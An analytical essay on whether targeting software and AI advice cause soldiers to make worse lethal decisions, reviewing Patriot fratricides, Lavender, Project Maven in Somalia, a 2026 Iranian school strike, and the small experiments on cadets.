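Armies have used software to pick out targets for more than twenty years, and some of the resulting strikes have killed the wrong people. Journalists and official inquiries have reconstructed a few of these cases. They can sometimes establish what the software showed and how long the operators had to decide. What the operators would have done without the software is much harder to establish, because bad data, orders and haste also affected their decisions.

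### The Patriot crews in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot, a ground-based missile and air defense system, shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The aircraft didn't answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. In the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a British board of inquiry found that they had followed their rules for self-defence. It also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and that their training hadn't focused on spotting false alarms. If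 this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

This looks like a commission error, but the crew had very little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. They also lacked a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew didn't know about. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered weapons from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The board called all of these contributory factors and didn't estimate how much each one mattered. Even a more sceptical crew would have had a minute to decide what to do about an approaching object that gave no identification.

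The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, is a different kind of case, because it seems that nobody decided to shoot. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes what happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado accident, commanders had crews keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired, and the interceptor found the F/A-18. (Central Command's summary, in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes the battery and its headquarters as mistaking the jet itself for a missile.)

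On Hawley's account, this accident shows that an extra human step may give little protection if the people involved don't know what it controls. It isn't evidence that operators defer to recommendations. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley, who had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, thought this was unfair. The recommendation fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone quite well. By contrast, American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

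In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley reports that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The general who asked for a study of these accidents complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". The accident rate doesn't measure that trust, because it doesn't show how many false alarms the crews saw and how many they ignored.

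Patriot crews could have seen quite a few false alarms, and they might have caught dozens of them or none. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war and only nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to stop. Software that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would therefore have raised about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles.

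The record does show that the Army had taught the Patriot crews to trust the software. Tests had revealed that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never reached the crews' training. He therefore warns against blaming the operators too much. Skitka's students, by contrast, followed a machine even though she had told them it could fail.

There is also a hint of deskilling, though in identifying aircraft rather than in moral judgement. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied", but it blamed twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

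### Twenty seconds a target in Gaza

The Patriot crew had to hurry because they thought a missile was about to hit them. Israeli officers have described spending even less time deciding to kill people who were at home with their families.

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a program called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and being little more than a "stamp of approval". According to the officers, the only check was often that the target was a man. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb.

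The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful.

Other evidence supports parts of Abraham's account. The army had advertised the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups from their similarity to known ones. This is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, although the officer also said people made the final decisions. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Abraham's sources had also said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant. However,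 the evidence for the 20-second reviews is mainly the testimony of Abraham's sources.

If that testimony is accurate, the short reviews were probably a choice, since a large army could have reviewed that many targets more slowly. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly a week's work for 155 people.

But it isn't clear that the officers who made the checks were the ones who chose. Abraham's sources said that the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may be trusting the software too much, or he may be doing the job he was given. (The Belgian experiment on time pressure found no sign that rushed people attacked more on an AI's advice, so haste alone doesn't prove deference.)

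The moral part of the decision is even harder to attribute to the software. On these accounts, commanders decided how many bystanders could be killed in a strike on a junior militant. An officer who spent an hour confirming that a man belonged to Hamas could still have approved a strike that killed the man's family and neighbours. Isolating Lavender's effect would require comparing its targets with those human analysts proposed under the same limits on civilian deaths. If officers had spent just as little time on the analysts' targets, the problem would lie mostly in the orders.

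### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect objects such as people and vehicles in video from drones and other sensors. The US military introduced it in Somalia in December 2017, at a base used by special forces. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, and the news site The Intercept published the journalist Namir Shabibi's analysis of what followed, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). It concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

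The analysis compares Airwars's records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. The first three rows of the table show the analysis's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
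| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven to slightly over one in five, but this could be chance. By a rough calculation, the rise isn't statistically significant with so few strikes.

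The rules for strikes also loosened in March 2017, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Before that, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could generally target suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab only if they threatened the United States. Afterwards they could kill anyone they judged to be a member. The earlier rules had also required near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. According to Bot Mutiny, the change also gave lower-ranking commanders the power to approve strikes.

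Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without the software. The directive also blurs the comparison because it came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period combines some 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the looser ones. Comparing those nine months with the nine after Maven's arrival would be more informative, although there might be too few strikes to draw a conclusion.

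Civilian deaths are also difficult to count. Airwars estimated that 71 to 139 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Its minimum for just two of those years is now 79, so it has apparently found more deaths or changed how it counts them. Airwars relies heavily on local Somali media and social media, so better local reporting in the later period could make later strikes look more harmful than earlier ones. Its figures are still probably much more accurate than those of US Africa Command, which had admitted to two deaths by 2020.

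Nobody outside the US government knows which strikes used Maven, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the article, that even the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Maven increased or reduced civilian deaths. But the data count against any claim that it made the whole campaign safer for civilians. The US government's 2018 paper had suggested that such software could do this. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon.

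In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men in the vehicle died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

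If this account is right, the software correctly reported a vehicle, and people decided that it was a threat. Information automation can therefore lead to a death just by drawing operators' attention to someone they would otherwise have overlooked. But we can't blame automation bias, because we don't know whether the commander would have been more careful if a soldier had spotted the vehicle.

### The school in Minab

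On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. Livingstone reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

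Within two weeks of the strike, a Pentagon report attributed it to a US "targeting error", according to *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026). The military has not published its full findings. In July, members of Congress called for their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That same week, sources told CNN that commanders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, 2026).

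Most of what we know about AI's part in the strike on the Iranian school comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased internal review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that they blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) gives a similar summary. Erfan's headline goes further than the officials did, since they named AI as only one of several causes.

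An earlier Bloomberg report may explain the bad data. This account of it relies on a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reposted by the forum user E. Pluribus Unum (2026), a poor source for so important a detail. According to that summary, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site was a school but recorded this in a program that wasn't connected to the official target database, and the correction never reached the commanders.

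If that is true, the strike resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which happened without any AI. A careful planner who relied on the same database could have made the same mistake. But someone who looked at recent images might have noticed the wall or the school, and it matters whether AI is the reason nobody did.

"Too much reliance on AI" could mean automation bias, where an operator approved a recommendation without looking at the images. It could also mean that leaders cut the staff who checked targets and expected software to make up for the loss. The operator might then have had good reason to think that someone else had checked. Better training or a better screen might help with the first problem, but the second requires more staff.

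The pace of the war made careful checks harder. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on the school, since many people work on targets at once and may have prepared some of them long before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

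Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is a reasonable worry, but it isn't evidence about the person who approved this strike. The public still doesn't know whether the software proposed the school as a target, what it displayed about the building, or whether anyone raised a doubt.

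### What operational logs could show

Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon investigation, which The Intercept published, into a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. Inquiries like this one start after a strike has gone wrong, so even a complete set of them would miss the occasions when an operator rejected bad advice and nobody died.

Logs of every recommendation, including the ones that operators rejected, would be much more useful. But researchers could learn little from the overall acceptance rate alone. If 95 of every 100 recommended targets are sound, operators who catch all five bad ones will accept 95 per cent, and so will operators who reject five at random without looking. Researchers would need separate acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations.

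An army could measure how often officers catch targeting errors under real pressure, which no accident inquiry has done. A second team could review a random sample of accepted and rejected targets, with plenty of time and without knowing what the first officer decided. The army could also add known mistakes to the target list, as airports do when they show baggage screeners fake images of weapons, and remove them before they reach anyone who can fire.

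The logs should also record how long each officer spent, whether he opened the original video or images, and whether a person or a program proposed the target. If officers approve bad targets equally often from both sources, they don't defer to the software more than to people. If they catch fewer mistakes when they have less time, whatever the source, time pressure is the more likely cause of the errors.

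The most useful entries for studying the moral part of the decision would be the expected number of civilian deaths and the limit in force that day. If approvals cluster just below the limit and shift whenever commanders change it, the orders affect officers' decisions more than the advice does. If officers under the same limit accept more expected deaths when a program recommends the strike than when a colleague does, that would be the first good evidence from a real war that a machine's advice changes how they weigh lives.

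Armed forces would hold most of these records. The US commands for Africa and the Middle East and the Israeli army know which strikes used software, and Palantir may have technical records of how people used Maven. It isn't clear whether any of them keep records of rejected recommendations or the time spent on each recommendation. They have good reasons not to publish individual targets, but they could publish acceptance and error rates. There is a precedent in the Patriot inquiry, for which the Defense Science Board heard from researchers outside the armed forces, kept its full report classified and released a public summary.

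## How strong the evidence is

Most of what we know about moral decisions made with automation comes from experiments, because armed forces publish little about how operators use their software. The most relevant experiments are few and mostly small, and one group of researchers ran many of them.

### What the 2022 review had to infer

When Prével and colleagues first posted their review in 2022, they found hardly any experiments on how automation affects moral decisions, so they relied on studies of accuracy, such as those on mammograms, prescriptions and Rovira's simulated battlefield. They inferred that people might follow bad advice even when the consequences are grave, but left open whether this applies to commanders and drone crews.

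The review's caution is justified because the choices Rovira's participants made had no real consequences. It also cites evidence that people check a machine more carefully when a mistake would do more damage. If that is right, experiments without real stakes will exaggerate how much operators defer to machines.

The reviewers also combined two findings about the sense of agency. Berberian and colleagues found that automation weakened it, and Caspar's group found that people with a weaker sense of agency behaved more antisocially. Together, the findings suggest that automation could make a drone operator behave worse. But they came from different participants doing different tasks, and someone who feels less in control of an autopilot won't necessarily become more willing to hurt anyone.

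Prével and colleagues last revised the review in January 2023. Since then, the Belgian team has reported four experiments in which cadets or officers make choices with a machine's advice, and Tossell and colleagues have added one with US cadets. This is real progress, since very few such experiments existed before. A later review by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff covers machines as "moral proxies", which people can use to disguise or carry out questionable behaviour. That fits a commander who wants an excuse better than it fits an operator who wants to choose well but gets bad advice.

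There is still little research on this subject. Lo Bue and colleagues invited studies of how people make ethical decisions alongside highly autonomous systems, and in May 2026 they introduced the four they had published. One was about how shoppers read customer ratings, and another about whether Norwegians would accept shared automated vehicles. None of the four tested an operator making a moral choice with a machine's advice.

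### The main experiments compared

The table includes the studies most relevant to whether people follow a machine or feel less responsible because of it. "Values in conflict" means that better information alone would not settle the choice.

| Study | Participants | Values in conflict? | Comparison without advice? | Measures | Result | Preregistered or repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues, grid task | 31 Belgian cadets | Yes | Minimal help | Attacks, expected losses, delay estimates, responsibility | Little change in choices, less responsibility | No preregistration reported; later tasks build on it |
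| *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Military cadets | Yes | Yes | Attacks, agency, responsibility | Advice influenced choices; less responsibility | Builds on the grid task |
| Salatino and colleagues, time pressure | 36 Belgian cadets and officers | Yes | Yes | Attacks, responsibility | No reported effect on attacks, slightly less responsibility | No preregistration reported; same team ran a similar task |
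| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Yes | First answer only | Choice among five options, reasons | About half moved with either adviser | No preregistration reported |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students, 423 online adults | No | First answer only | Identification, confidence, firing | Most answers reversed when the robot disagreed | Preregistered; second experiment repeated the main result |
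| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 54 and 27 Australian trainee officers | No | Yes | Correct decisions, confidence | Labels had no significant effect | No preregistration reported; same result in both rounds |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | No | Some rounds | Switching after advice | Switching varied with experience of AI | Preregistered; repeated with West Point cadets |
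| Berberian and colleagues | 13 adults | No | Lowest automation setting | Delay estimates, ratings of causation | Less agency with more automation | Cadets' delay estimates later showed no such effect |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | About 61 deciders per condition | Yes, over money | People deciding alone | Selfish choices, responsibility | Less responsibility, no significant rise in selfishness | An earlier, larger rise did not recur |
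| Manz and colleagues | Clinicians treating 20,506 patients | Partly | Clinics waiting to start | Recorded conversations, late treatment | Conversations roughly quadrupled | One randomized trial |

The largest experiments tend to be the least relevant to how automation changes operators' moral decisions. Both studies listed as preregistered asked people to identify something. The research on delegated cheating involved over 8,000 people, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*, while the grid task had 31 cadets deciding about soldiers' lives. This imbalance will probably last because cadets are scarcer and cost more to recruit than online volunteers.

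*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the same 81 Australian trainees as the longer paper in the table, so counting the two papers separately would overstate the evidence. The longer paper suggests that some of the ethical worry about this software is unwarranted or at least premature, while Dobos and colleagues say it would be too hasty to conclude that the software will make no difference in battle. The second view is safer because the experiment was so small.

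### What 62 cadets can show

In the US cadet study, 10 of the 21 people with a human adviser changed their answer after the first recommendation (47.6 per cent), as did 20 of the 41 with a robot (48.8 per cent). The gap is only 1.2 percentage points, which makes it tempting to conclude that the adviser's identity doesn't matter. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is

0.012 ± 1.96 × √(0.488 × 0.512 / 41 + 0.476 × 0.524 / 21) = 0.012 ± 0.263.

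The data are compatible with the robot swaying a share of people anywhere from 25 percentage points lower than the human's share to 27 points higher. An army would care a great deal about a 25-point difference. To narrow the interval to ten points either way, researchers would need about 190 cadets in each group.

Tossell and colleagues planned a better check, an equivalence test, which assesses whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 0.75 of a point on their five-point scale. They don't report the test's result in the article, but they conclude that robots can influence moral judgements "as effectively as human advisors".

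The test would have been hard to pass if run on the average scores after the first recommendation. The article reports standard deviations of 1.52 with a human adviser and 1.42 with a robot, which give a standard error of about 0.40 for the difference between the averages. To pass at the usual 5 per cent level, the 90 per cent interval for that difference has to lie inside the limits. The interval would extend about 0.67 either side of the difference, so the averages would have had to be within about 0.08 of a point of each other. A test of how far each cadet's score moved would probably have been easier to pass, but the article doesn't report how much those movements varied.

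Even a passing result would have been consistent with a fairly large difference. If three quarters of the cadets with a robot went one option further than they would have with a human, and the rest chose the same option, the averages would differ by 0.75.

### Who drops out of the analysis

Salatino and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 cadets for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, and they recruited 31. But for each measure they left out anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average. The degrees of freedom they report imply that only 27 cadets remained in the analysis of attacks.

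This rule makes sense for reaction times, because a very slow response may just mean that someone looked away, but it is a bad one for moral choices. A cadet who refused on principle to endanger any comrade would probably count as an outlier, even though his answers are what the experiment is about. The preprint doesn't say what made each excluded cadet an outlier.

The time-pressure experiment has a similar problem. By the same reasoning, Salatino and colleagues analysed the attacks of 28 of their 36 participants and the responsibility ratings of 34. They don't explain the difference, but some participants may have missed too many of the four-second deadlines.

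These experiments are more precise than one might expect from so few cadets. Each cadet in the grid task made 135 decisions and was compared with himself, which removes many of the effects of differences between people. But more decisions from the same 31 cadets can't show how other soldiers would behave.

### Cadets, invented screens and simple advice

Few participants had done anything like the job. Of the 81 Australian trainees, four said they had combat experience and ten had operated a remote weapon, while 68 had played computer shooting games. The US cadets averaged 19 years old. Prével and colleagues report that experience seems to protect people from relying too much on a machine in difficult tasks, so serving operators might resist bad advice better than cadets do. They might also follow good advice less often, which is harder to notice and could be just as harmful.

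Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model how the military identifies targets. The Australian researchers did aim for realism, but trainees noticed that the same actors kept reappearing and that the enemy always behaved in an obviously hostile way. The soldiers the trainees were supposed to protect didn't wear uniforms like those of Australian or allied forces, so it was hard to tell which side anyone was on.

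The US cadets had the most realistic setting, but both groups received the moral advice as text. One cadet with a human adviser wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was," meaning the adviser. For someone like that, the study was effectively comparing two names attached to the same message rather than a robot with a person, so a large difference in their effects would be surprising.

The advice was also much simpler than what current AI systems can give. The grid program only did a little arithmetic, and Holbrook's robot disagreed at random. A current language model can explain a recommendation and answer an operator's objections. This could make bad advice more persuasive, or it could let the operator discover that the reasons are poor. None of the military experiments in the table tested that kind of conversation.

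The software in the Australian experiment was right about half the time, which gave soldiers reason to distrust its labels. The experiment may therefore have underestimated how far soldiers would follow more reliable software when it is wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use software that is right 80 per cent of the time, which would be a better test of automation bias.

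A single session is also too short to test some of the most important claims. The Australian session took about 20 minutes, and people can lose trust in a machine in that time but not a moral skill. The US cadets had three months with their adviser but faced only one dilemma. The researchers didn't include a comparison group of cadets who had just met their adviser, so they acknowledge that they can't tell how much the three months mattered.

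### Ratings, scales and conduct

Much of the research measures how people judge decisions instead of what they decide. In *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments*, for example, participants only judged other people's driving, which tells us very little about what they would do if they were driving.

Dobos and colleagues present their experiment as an advance on surveys because they recorded what trainees did. It is an improvement, but clicking a mouse at an actor is very different from shooting someone.

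Researchers also have to decide how to interpret each choice. In the US cadet study, the five options led to about 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4 million deaths. A cadet who moved from the first option to the second after advice to minimise total deaths counts as having shifted towards that advice, but on the figures shown he only transferred some of the deaths from soldiers to civilians, without reducing the total. A better measure of whether cadets followed the recommendation would be how many chose an option with fewer total deaths.

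Several of the papers also contain reporting errors, such as the percentages that the Australian team seems to have mislabelled. Tossell and colleagues give two p-values for the same test of cadets with a human adviser (0.006 in the text and 0.012 in a table). Both are significant, so the conclusion doesn't change, but errors like this are a good reason to want the raw data.

### One group behind several results

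Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue wrote all three Belgian studies in the table. With funding from Belgian Defence, three of them also wrote the review that called for such experiments. Caspar led the research on electric shocks that the review relies on to link agency with behaviour. A flaw in the team's usual methods could affect several results at once, and its members may share assumptions that other researchers would challenge, though there is nothing suspicious about a small team pursuing its own question.

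The team's finding about agency in morally hard decisions reversed between experiments, which shows why repetition matters. Similarly, the Australian researchers' pilot study suggested that labels had some influence on moral decisions, but their more carefully controlled experiment did not confirm this. If they had stopped at the pilot, people might now be citing it as evidence of automation bias among soldiers.

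Salatino and colleagues have put their materials and the raw data from the grid task online, so independent researchers could check whether the results change when the excluded cadets are included, without recruiting anyone. Another laboratory could then run the task with advice that is sometimes wrong, which would be much more informative than an exact repeat.

### How much better the experiments could be

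Some of these weaknesses are hard to avoid. No ethics committee would let researchers give a drone crew bad advice about a real strike to see whether they followed it. Serving operators are busy, and armed forces have understandable reasons to keep their interfaces secret. Researchers may therefore have to invent an interface so they can publish enough detail for others to repeat the experiment.

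Simple tasks also have advantages. The Australian team points out that plain, repetitive clips helped keep other influences out of the experiment. With a crowded, realistic scene, it would have been harder to tell whether the labels had caused any effect.

Secrecy doesn't excuse all of the weaknesses in this evidence, because researchers working under it can still preregister a study, include a group that gets no advice, report whom they excluded and publish the results of the tests they planned.

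Better simulators should help with realism. Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich are developing one for military aviation, meant to be as realistic as possible. They want to learn how to divide work between a pilot and an AI so that the pilot can make the most morally justifiable decision without becoming overloaded or deferring too readily. They plan to track eye movements and other behaviour in situations that are uncertain, change quickly and offer more than two choices. Eye tracking could show whether a pilot looked at a village before accepting a recommendation to attack near it, which neither the pilot's final choice nor a responsibility rating would reveal.

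A realistic cockpit won't solve the problem of small samples, though. If only 30 pilots can take part, splitting them into one group with advice and one without would give even less precise results than the US cadet study. It would be better for every pilot to fly comparable missions with and without advice, in random order, and for some of the advice to be wrong.
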